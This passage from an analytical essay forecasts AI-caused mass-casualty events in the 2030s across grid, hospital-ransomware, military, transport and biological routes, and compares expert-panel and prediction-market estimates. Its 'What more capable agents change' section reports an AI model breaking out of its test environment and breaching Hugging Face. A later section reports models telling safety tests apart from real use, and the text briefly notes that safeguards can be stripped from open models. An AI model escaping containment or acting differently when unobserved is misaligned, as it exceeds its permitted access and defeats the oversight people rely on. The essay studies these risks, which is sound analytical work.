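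Power grids have protective devices that disconnect overloaded equipment whatever the control software does, much as the interlocks on the Therac-20 protected patients from its faulty software. But when one line disconnects, its load moves to other lines, which may then disconnect too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) connects AI to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly, minor failures can combine into a disaster even if every part seems to work as intended.

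A blackout of around ten hours in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, gives some idea of how many people a large power failure can kill. Investigators blamed technical problems, and AI had no known role. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* counts eight reported deaths. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025) compared all deaths in Spain over three days with the number expected and estimated 147 extra deaths, an increase of 4.2%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so the blackout may have had no effect on the total.

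If an AI error had caused this blackout, a forecasting question with a threshold of 50 deaths would have resolved No based on the eight identified victims, but could have resolved Yes based on an estimate of 147 deaths.

The blackout happened in mild spring weather. A blackout lasting several days in a severe winter or a heat wave would be far more dangerous, because homes would lose heating or cooling and hospital generators could run out of fuel. Operators usually restore power before that happens. If an AI error only switched equipment off, operators could reverse it fairly easily, but if it damaged large transformers, repairs could take months.

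### Why cyberattacks have caused few confirmed deaths

In June 2024, attackers disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for hospitals in London. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) reports that hospitals postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Local health officials found that 170 patients had suffered harm, mostly at a low level, according to Cyber Daily.

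One patient died unexpectedly during the attack, and the hospital's investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed. Claims Journal (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

Ransomware has probably killed many more people than that. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked attacks on American hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. The number of patients fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and returned to normal within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths rose by 34% to 38%. An earlier estimate, quoted by the security company ThreatDown, was that deaths among hospitalized Medicare patients rise from about 3 in 100 to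 about 4 in 100 during an attack.

One extra death per 100 patients is very hard to notice. In a hospital with 500 such patients, 15 would normally die. An attack would raise that to about 20, and doctors could not tell which five would otherwise have lived.

The same figures show why no single attack is known to have killed 50 people. At one extra death per 100 patients, an attack would have to affect about 5,000 patients to kill that many, so it would have to disable many large hospitals at once. The earlier estimate was that attacks across the United States killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, which is about as many deaths in six years as the LEAP question requires from one event.

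Even a suspected death can be hard to attribute to a cyberattack. In September 2020, a woman with an aortic aneurysm died after a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, led to her being sent to a different emergency department. Cyber Daily includes her among the people believed to have died because of a cyberattack. *Ransomware*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the link as speculation and such claims as contentious. Saira Ghafur, a doctor and digital health specialist, told The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, that nobody really knows how much the Synnovis attack worsened patient outcomes.

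The attackers' motives also keep the number of deaths down. Ransomware groups want money, and a hospital is most likely to pay if it expects to get its systems back. Staff can also limit the harm by postponing operations, keeping records on paper and sending ambulances elsewhere. The count of confirmed deaths is therefore low partly because attacks kill fewer patients than they could, but also because nobody has traced many of the deaths to an attack.

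### What more capable agents change

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a review backed by more than 30 countries, concluded that AI could help with many steps of a cyberattack but could not reliably complete a long attack alone. According to TechInformed's summary, AI agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors.

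Agents have since overcome much of that limitation. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which advanced models explored simulated corporate networks, exploited weaknesses and eventually gained extensive control. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* cites the incident as adding to the debate about AI safety.

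To cause mass deaths, an AI agent that controls an office network would still have to reach the equipment that keeps people alive and do enough damage that staff couldn't switch to manual operation or backup supplies. Better hacking skills do little to overcome backups such as a working generator or a stock of paper forms.

AI agents could still make mass deaths more likely by letting one group attack many hospitals at once. When one hospital in a region loses its computer systems, its neighbors can take its patients. If ten lose theirs on the same night, patients may have nowhere to go, and the death toll could be more than ten times that of a single attack.

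Until now, the people most able to disable a hospital network have mostly been criminals who want payment or governments that fear retaliation. If capable AI agents are available to anyone, a person who simply wants to kill may also be able to disable one without years of training. This is the main reason to expect the 2030s to be worse than the record so far.

### Military systems

Fewer things have to happen for an AI error to kill 50 people when weapons are involved, because weapons are built to kill. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), which studies threats to humanity, reports that several countries already use AI decision-support systems in military operations. These systems analyze intelligence and make recommendations to commanders. For a mistaken recommendation to kill 50 people, a commander must accept it and the target must be crowded.

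Human review is supposed to catch the mistake, though it failed to at Minab. Even if AI is as accurate as human planners, it could cause more mistaken strikes by speeding up target selection. Suppose one approved target in 1,000 is wrong, whether people or software select it. A force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every 20 days, while a force that strikes 1,000 a day, roughly the pace at the start of the Iran war, will hit about one a day.

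Most of those mistakes would kill fewer than 50 people, since most targets are not full schools or apartment blocks. Over a long war, however, even if only a small share of the mistakes hit crowded sites, at least one could kill 50 or more.

Military escalation is less likely but could be much deadlier. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that AI systems could fail, be hacked or respond badly to changing circumstances, making rivals more likely to misread each other. For example, one country's software might classify a military exercise as preparation for an attack and recommend moving missiles. The other country's software might then classify the missile movement as confirmation of a threat. Commanders acting on these systems' advice could start the fighting without either system firing a weapon.

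It is hard to find evidence on how likely this is, because governments keep most such incidents secret and a near miss leaves no victims for journalists to investigate. The best protection is probably time to decide. A commander with an hour can call the other side or check another source, but one with two minutes may have to rely on the software.

The military route also requires forecasters to decide whether intended deaths count, which the other routes don't. An AI-assisted strike that kills 60 enemy soldiers may have worked as planned. If a forecaster includes intended deaths, one large war with AI-assisted targeting would probably meet the threshold of 50 even if every strike went as planned.

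### Transport accidents and shared faults

A self-driving car carries only a few people, so to kill 50 it would have to hit a crowd or a full bus, or cause a very large pileup. A faulty airliner could kill that many in a single crash, as the Boeing 737 MAX did twice. Trains and ferries also carry enough passengers.

Cars become a route to mass deaths when thousands of them run the same software. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but every car in a fleet could misread the same road marking or receive the same faulty update. The expected number of deaths is

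**deaths = vehicles affected × chance that each one crashes × deaths per crash**

Suppose a faulty update reaches one million cars. If one in 1,000 crashes before the company reacts, and one crash in 20 kills someone, the result is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 deaths. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, the same fault would probably kill at most one person. These figures are illustrative, but larger fleets could increase the death toll from a single fault even if each car becomes safer.

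The hardest condition to meet is that many cars fail dangerously at the same time. Companies can release an update to a small part of the fleet first, and a car that detects a problem can slow down and stop. A thousand stopped cars might block ambulances, but they would kill far fewer people than a thousand cars accelerating through red lights. The company may also be able to halt the fleet remotely, although a cyberattacker who controls the update system could spread the fault and lock the company out.

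Whether 50 such deaths would count as one event depends mainly on their timing. If a faulty update causes 50 fatal crashes in an afternoon, most people would call it a single disaster, even if the crashes happen in different cities. If a weakness in detecting motorcycles kills two people a month for more than two years, the deaths also share a cause, but they look more like ordinary road accidents. Only the first case would fall within Carlini's three-day limit. LEAP's summary refers only to an "event", so a judge would have to decide whether each case qualifies.

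A reasonable rule would count the crashes as one event if the same fault caused them all before the company had a realistic chance to stop the fleet. The afternoon of crashes would qualify, but the motorcycle deaths would not, because the company should have found the pattern after the first few. The motorcycle deaths may still be the worse failure, since people had months to prevent them.

In the early 2030s, aircraft seem more likely than self-driving cars to cause a transport accident that kills 50 people, because one error in one aircraft could be enough. However, aviation regulators approve new systems slowly, which may keep advanced AI out of the cockpit for much of the decade. A large fleet of self-driving cars can reach the roads sooner, but it would take a rarer type of failure for one to cause that many deaths.

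### Biological misuse

Official warnings about using AI as a weapon have concentrated on biology. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said his greatest concern about AI misuse was terrorists developing biological weapons or creating new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He also said MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods. However, he said his fear about biological weapons had not come true, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

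Anthropic's reports describe a few worrying uses of its models, but no attacks. In September 2026 the company described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research with potential weapons applications, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). EconoTimes notes that Anthropic did not claim the users intended harm. The cases involve only Anthropic's models, so they give little idea of how many people are trying to do something similar with other companies' models.

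The next condition is that AI gives a would-be attacker help they could not easily get elsewhere. Researchers call this "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Results differ sharply between work on a computer and work in a laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience difficult questions and computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Experts had taken four of the tests using the internet but not AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The novices were not getting the most out of the models, which often scored higher on their own.

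*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks and set them tasks modeled on producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference is much too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks.

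With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with AI did better on most of the tasks, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

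One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and offer another explanation, that the AI often gave incorrect advice. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

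Novices may also be the wrong group to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Fewer people have this training, but those who do start closer to success than novices.

Physical work still seems to be the step most likely to stop an attacker, though the evidence is a year and a half old and concerns models that developers have since replaced. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid detection and cause harm outside the laboratory, none of which these studies measured. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, far fewer than 50, even though the FBI concluded that an experienced government scientist had sent them.

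Developers' pre-release tests are often too small to settle the question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how much its model Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices. The trial covered only planning, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection treated the result as one piece of evidence and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

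Comparing a new model with an existing one shows how much risk the new model adds, but not how much AI has added in total. If each of ten successive models were 20% more helpful to an attacker than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the tenth would be about six times as helpful as the model that came before the first.

Even a large gain in laboratory skill would raise the danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Let *s* be the share of today's risk that depends on novices' laboratory skill. If that part of the risk grows fivefold and the rest stays the same, the total becomes (1 − *s*) + 5*s* times today's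 risk, which is double when *s* is 25%. The forecasters' answer is therefore consistent with them thinking that about three quarters of today's risk comes from other sources, such as laboratory accidents or skilled attackers.

### Why multiplying the links can mislead

A natural way to turn a chain of conditions into a forecast is to estimate the chance of each one and multiply. This works only if each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions have already been met:

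**P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)**

People often estimate each condition separately instead, which can make the result much too low.

A cyberattack on a regional power grid in winter would kill 50 people only if the attackers took control, staff failed to regain it quickly, backup power and heating failed, and rescuers could not reach people in time. If a fifth of regions are poorly prepared, and each of these four events has a 60% chance of happening there and a 10% chance elsewhere, the average chance of each event is (0.2 × 60%) + (0.8 × 10%), or 20%.

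| Step | Average chance | Chance once the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers take control | 20% | 20% |
| Staff fail to regain it quickly | 20% | 40% |
| Backup power and heating fail | 20% | 55% |
| Rescuers can't reach people in time | 20% | 59% |
| **All four** | **0.16%** | **2.6%** |

The correct answer is 2.6%, about 16 times the 0.16% you get by multiplying the averages. The later steps are more likely after a successful break-in because the region is then more likely to be badly prepared. Poorly prepared regions make up a fifth of all regions but account for 60% of successful break-ins, and a region that neglected its computer security has probably neglected its generators too.

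In the same example, if better AI agents made every break-in succeed, the chance that an attack kills 50 people would rise from 2.6% to 4.4%. More frequent attacks would matter more. If the chance stayed at 2.6% per attack, ten attacks in a decade, each on a randomly chosen region, would bring a 23% chance of at least one disaster, and 50 attacks would bring a 73% chance.

A forecaster who looks at only one route can also underestimate the risk. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chance of a disaster in the 2030s is 23% from attacks on power grids, 15% from military systems, 10% from transport and 5% from biological misuse. If the routes are independent, the chance that none leads to a disaster is 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 56%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 44%, nearly twice the chance from power grid attacks alone.

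Unlike correlation within a chain, correlation between routes lowers the chance of at least one disaster. If weak regulation made all four routes dangerous at once, disasters would tend to happen together. The chance of at least one would then be between 23% and 44%, and the chance of several would be higher.

Forecasters can also overstate the risk. They may forget a condition, such as an attacker's willingness to kill, or count the same disaster twice. For instance, an attack on a fleet of self-driving cars could appear under both cyberattacks and transport.

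### Will safeguards keep pace?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers in the end, though attackers may adopt it sooner (*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Windows on Theory). He argues that software is insecure partly because companies prefer to spend programmers' time on new features. If AI makes programming very cheap, they can afford to fix the flaws too. Hospitals and city governments that can't pay for a full-time security team could use AI agents to install updates and watch for intruders around the clock.

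The delay could matter a great deal for hospitals. Ghafur believes that health systems around the world are much further behind on cybersecurity than finance, transport and energy. An attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to approve it and connect it to old equipment. Restricting the models is not a simple answer, because limits on harmful uses can also slow the development of tools that find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Inside Privacy's account of the International AI Safety Report.

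On biological risks, Barak is less sure which side AI favors. He sees restrictions on what models will answer as a way to gain time for other defenses, such as early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. But almost 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

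Restrictions may not delay attackers for long. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models are four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open model and try to remove its safeguards. If the gap stays that short and applies to biology, an ability that companies restrict in January could be freely available by May. Attackers in the 2030s will almost certainly have unrestricted access to models better than those that worried MI5 in 2026.

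Protection will then depend mostly on physical and medical defenses, which governments have been slow to require. Britain's guidance on screening customers and DNA orders is voluntary, although the government says it could make screening mandatory. Gounder argues that the United States also has gaps in its rules on DNA screening and risky research.

Another problem, according to Fattahi (2026) in a summary also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that models have learned to distinguish safety tests from normal use, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in a power station. The Future Society says the capacity to respond to a serious AI incident "exists on paper only". Governments, which already have experience preparing for floods and epidemics, could fix that before 2030 with regular exercises.

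Safeguards for transport have the best chance of keeping up, because a company can test an update on a few vehicles and regulators can ground a fleet. Military safeguards have the worst chance, because armed forces buy AI largely for its speed, and giving reviewers an hour to check each target would take much of that speed away. A country at war is unlikely to accept such a rule unless it believes its enemy will do the same.

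## What expert panels and forecasting platforms predict

Estimating the chance of each route separately takes a lot of work, so several organizations ask people for one overall probability. The Forecasting Research Institute does this through LEAP, and MIT and the University of Queensland did it in their Delphi study. The platforms Metaculus and Manifold accept forecasts from anyone. The probabilities for a large AI disaster before 2032 range from about 16% to 80%. Part of that gap comes from different thresholds for what counts as a large disaster, but some of the forecasts contradict each other even after accounting for this.

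### LEAP's ninth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes LEAP as a three-year survey, designed so that its organizers can see how opinions change as AI does. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry.

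The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included the Forecasting Research Institute's question about whether an AI-driven event would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Assuming such an event happens at all, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035.

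Surprisingly, the superforecasters gave the higher number. In a 2022 tournament, experts put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity this century at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to a post by Rose Hadshar and the Institute. The eight-point difference in LEAP may be due to chance, since the panel has so few superforecasters. But it suggests that superforecasters' skepticism about extinction doesn't extend to smaller disasters, for which they can find precedents.

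The experts expect very few major events to be global catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they gave a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Some respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything that large could happen.

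A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across LEAP's questions to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. If the 62% forecast is typical of those questions, many experts gave a very different number.

### Converting the answers to the 2030s

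LEAP's published medians do not include a probability for the 2030s, but they can be used to estimate one. The first step is to take the chance that an event happens by 2050 and multiply it by the chance that it happens early, if it happens at all. For the experts, this gives 15.5% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035 (0.62 × 0.50). With the original 62% by 2050, there are now three points on a curve of cumulative probability.

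None of the three falls at the start or end of the decade, so the next step is to fill in the years between. The formula P = 1 − exp(−*rT*) can be turned round to give the total hazard, which is the yearly rates added up:

**total hazard = −ln(1 − P)**

where ln is the natural logarithm, the reverse of exp. The table assumes that "by 2031" means by the end of that year, and it counts from the middle of 2026.

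| By the end of | Chance of an event | Total hazard | Average yearly rate since the date above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 15.5% | 0.168 | 3.1% |
| 2035 | 31% | 0.371 | 5.1% |
| 2050 | 62% | 0.968 | 4.0% |

If the rate is constant within each period, the total hazard for the three and a half years to the end of 2029 is 0.107, which gives a 10% chance of an event. By the end of 2039, the total hazard is 0.530 (0.371 plus four years at 4.0% a year), which gives a 41% chance. The chance that the *first* event falls in the 2030s is the difference, about 31%.

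The chance of *any* event in the 2030s also depends on how a disaster before 2030 would affect the risk of another. If an early disaster doesn't change the rate, the hazard for the decade is 0.530 − 0.107 = 0.423, and the chance is about 34%. If every early disaster led to rules that prevented a second one before 2040, the chance would stay at 31%. If an early disaster made another certain in the 2030s, the chance would be 41%.

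| Group | An event by 2040 | First event in the 2030s | Any event in the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| Superforecasters | 47% | 36% | 40% |
| Public, if it shares the experts' timing | 23% | 17% | 18% |

The experts' 34% falls within the 24% to 55% range from counting past failures. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two estimates aren't independent, since a careful panelist may have started from the same airplane crashes.

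Most of the assumptions make little difference. If "by 2031" and "by 2035" mean the start of those years, the experts' chance of a first event in the 2030s is 30% instead of 31%. Drawing straight lines between the probabilities instead of using hazards gives 29%. Respondents to the timing question may also have imagined an event at any time, even after 2050. The correct multiplier would then be the chance that an event *ever* happens. If that were 75%, the result would be 33%.

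Multiplying two medians is riskier, because the panel member with the median forecast on one question may not have the median forecast on the other.

| Expert | Event by 2050 | If so, by 2035 | Event by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| B | 62% | 20% | 12% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| **Median** | **62%** | **50%** | **15%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 31%, but multiplying each expert's own answers and then taking the median gives 15%. If A had answered 20% on timing, B 80% and C 50%, that median would have been 45%.

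The error disappears if the experts who think an event is most likely also expect it soonest, as they should if they assume a constant yearly rate. Someone who assumes a rate of 10% a year should give a 67% chance that an event comes by 2035 if it comes by 2050, compared with 45% for someone who assumes 2% a year. So the real error is probably much smaller than in the example. The Institute could remove it by multiplying each respondent's answers together and publishing the median of the results.

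Apart from a slightly slower start, the experts' median answers also imply an oddly steady yearly risk, with the danger in 2045 about the same as in 2027. A constant rate of 4% a year from now until 2050 would produce their 62%, with almost exactly half of that chance falling before the end of 2035, as in their answers. The experts may have concluded that better safeguards will offset wider use, or they may have been unsure about dates and chosen round numbers such as 25% and 50%.

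Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century, when will it* (2019) adds to the doubt. It concerns a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In December 2024, the median date from its 161 forecasters was 2036, with a quarter of the probability before July 2029. LEAP's dates are nearly the same, although its event could be millions of times smaller. One would expect an event with 50 deaths to come much sooner. Both groups may have been estimating when AI will become powerful in general, not when a particular kind of accident becomes likely.

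LEAP's scenarios suggest that the risk could depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. The median expert gave the far larger catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050 if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant, and 5% if AI can match the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. The forecast for reported cybercrime losses in 2031 was about 52% higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Nobody knows which of these increases would apply to the risk of an event with 50 deaths. If rapid progress doubled the hazard for the 2030s, the chance of at least one event in the decade would rise from 34% to 57%.

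### What the Delphi study found

Saeri and colleagues asked about larger harms over a shorter period and got much higher numbers. They had 272 participants from 37 countries. Of the 826 experts they invited by email or through colleagues' nominations, 163 took part, and the other participants came through professional networks and a self-nomination form. Between September and November 2025, 214 participants completed all three rounds.

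Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 rated AI's lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for late 2025 to late 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies take cost-effective measures.

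| Risk | "Catastrophic", business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | At least 5% |

These are the five risks with the highest average severity. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance with mitigations.

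Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into a single probability. They did not ask for the joint probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the top risk alone, if the other catastrophes happened only when that one did.

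### Why the two panels disagree

The conversion above implies that LEAP's experts see about a 13% chance of a qualifying event by the end of 2030. A single event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would easily qualify. If the two panels had held the same beliefs, and the Delphi experts had counted only single events with deaths or financial losses, they could not have given any risk more than about a 13% chance of being catastrophic, but they gave four of the five in the table a higher chance.

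Some of the gap arises because the 21.5% figure assumes that nobody adds safeguards, while LEAP's respondents could expect some. With safeguards, the highest Delphi figure is 12%. That is close to LEAP's 13%, but the two aren't directly comparable because LEAP's event can be 20,000 times less deadly than the Delphi study's.

The Delphi scale also covers ten types of harm, which MIT FutureTech says include the spread of malicious content and the loss of privacy. Counting more types raises the chance that at least one reaches the top level. If each of the ten independently had a 2% chance, the combined chance would be 18%. Intangible harm probably explains much of the figure for power centralization, but less of the figure for weapons and cyberattacks.

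The Delphi rule also lets harm add up over the five years, which makes the $100 billion threshold much easier to reach. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Linear interpolation between those years gives a total of about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. If AI were essential to 60% of that, ordinary fraud against Americans would be a "catastrophe" under the Delphi rule, even without any single event that LEAP would count.

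The panelists' backgrounds also differed. Almost all of the Delphi experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, while LEAP's panel includes economists and people from industry. Specialists may see dangers that others miss, but people who were already worried are more likely to choose the field and to volunteer for a survey about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and say their experts may be less well calibrated than practiced forecasters.

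Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters, provides a useful comparison because its question covers only deaths. In October 2024 its members gave a 10% chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. At a constant rate, that is about 5% over five years, roughly a quarter of the top Delphi figures. The individual answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and one forecaster said their estimate moved between 0.2% and 20%.

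Those six answers also show how much the method of averaging matters. Samotsvety used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%, while the median is 13% and the ordinary mean is 17%. LEAP reports medians, but the Delphi figures are ordinary means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If eight of ten experts say 5% and two say 85%, the mean is 21% but the median is 5%. Publishing the Delphi medians beside the means would show how much of the gap comes from a worried minority.

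### How five boxes can change an answer

Asking respondents to spread 100 points over five levels may also have raised the estimates. People with no firm opinion may start from an equal split of 20 points per level and adjust it too little. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the questioner divides up the possibilities. A yes-or-no question about a million deaths would not give respondents a starting point of 20%.

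A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each reported figure is a mixture of what the experts believe and an equal split:

**reported = (1 − w) × belief + w × 20%**

where *w* is the weight of the equal split. The figure for competitive dynamics with mitigations was 7%. Even if the experts believed that a catastrophe of that kind was impossible, *w* could not be more than 35%, because 0.35 × 20% is already 7%.

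With *w* at that maximum, a reported 10% would stand for a belief of just under 5%. The format could therefore explain much of the finding that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance. But the model can't explain the high figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, because a pull towards 20% lowers the reported figure for any belief above 20%. A reported 21.5% would stand for a belief of about 22%. These high figures must have some other cause, such as the choice of experts or the ten types of harm.

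The wording is also a problem, because experts had to say how likely each level of harm was "to occur" over five years, and more than one level can occur. AI fraud will certainly cause minor harm by 2030, for example, so an expert who also gives severe harm a 10% chance would need 110 points. Some experts may have rated only the worst outcome they expected, and others may have divided their points according to how common each level would be. The second group would have given "catastrophic" too few points, which could partly cancel the pull towards 20%.

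Saeri and colleagues say that their figures are broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a weak test, since 2.5% and 20% would pass it. A better test would be to have half of a new panel fill in the five boxes and the other half answer a single question about a million deaths. If the first half gave much higher numbers than the second, the format would be responsible for the difference.

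LEAP has had trouble with question formats too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised one of its reports after readers pointed out an error about a question that asked respondents to predict other people's judgments. A person's prediction of what most experts will say can differ from their prediction of what will happen.

### Metaculus contradicts LEAP

Metaculus forecasts from October 2025 gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would meet the lower threshold (100 deaths or $1 billion) before 2032, and a 40% chance that one would meet the higher threshold (1,000 deaths or $200 billion). The page for the cyberattack question by dschwarz and will_aldred also displayed these forecasts that month.

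The 80% is compatible with LEAP's much lower numbers, because a loss of $1 billion is far more common than one of $100 billion. The 40% conflicts with them, because an AI malfunction that killed 1,000 people or cost $200 billion would also meet LEAP's lower thresholds, and LEAP includes cyberattacks and weapons that the Metaculus question leaves out. The chance of a LEAP event by the end of 2031 should be at least as high as the Metaculus figure, but the experts' medians imply only 15.5%. Different definitions can't explain this gap, so at least one of the two groups must be badly wrong about the risk.

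The Metaculus figure has also moved a lot. A Samotsvety forecaster quoted it as 25% in October 2024, and over the next twelve months it rose to 40%, even though the event had a year less to happen in. As a constant yearly rate, it doubled from 4% to 8%. The 2024 rate was the same as the one LEAP's experts imply in 2026.

LEAP may be more reliable here because its organizers choose the panel. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and a question about AI disasters attracts people who worry about them. LEAP's answers are also eight months newer. But many Metaculus users have practice at forecasting, and they have a reason to be careful because they will eventually receive a score for this question.

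The next table extends the Metaculus forecasts into the 2030s at a constant rate, counted from October 2025.

| Forecast | Yearly rate | An event by 2040 | First event in the 2030s | Any event in the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts: 50 deaths or $100 billion | 3% to 5% | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| Metaculus: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 8% | 69% | 40% | 56% |
| Metaculus: 100 deaths or $1 billion | 26% | 97% | 31% | 93% |

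LEAP's experts and the Metaculus users who gave 80% disagree about the risk, even though both end up with a 31% chance of a first event in the 2030s. The experts think a disaster may never happen, while the Metaculus users think one will probably happen before 2030.

### Thin markets on Manifold

A market price is useful when many people have money at stake, because anyone who sees a mistake can profit by correcting it. Manifold's questions about AI disasters have few traders, who mostly bet play money. In late October 2025, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100* had 71 traders, one more than in a July copy of the page. The table shows the prices on both dates and the chance of a disaster they imply for each year, assuming none has happened before that year.

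| Year | July: by the end of that year | July: chance in that year | October: by the end of that year | October: chance in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 34% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| 2027 | 45% | 17% | 45% | 27% |
| 2028 | 53% | 15% | 54% | 16% |
| 2029 | 55% | 4% | 62% | 17% |
| 2030 | 71% | 36% | 71% | 24% |

In July, prices on Manifold implied a 4% chance of a disaster in 2029 and a 36% chance in 2030. A ninefold rise in danger in one year is hard to explain. Probably someone had bet on one date and nobody had adjusted the others. By October the prices were smoother, but prices set by such small bets are still a poor guide to any particular year.

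Traders' October prices put the chance of such a disaster before the 2030s at 62%. Taken at face value, that leaves at most a 38% chance that the first one comes in the 2030s.

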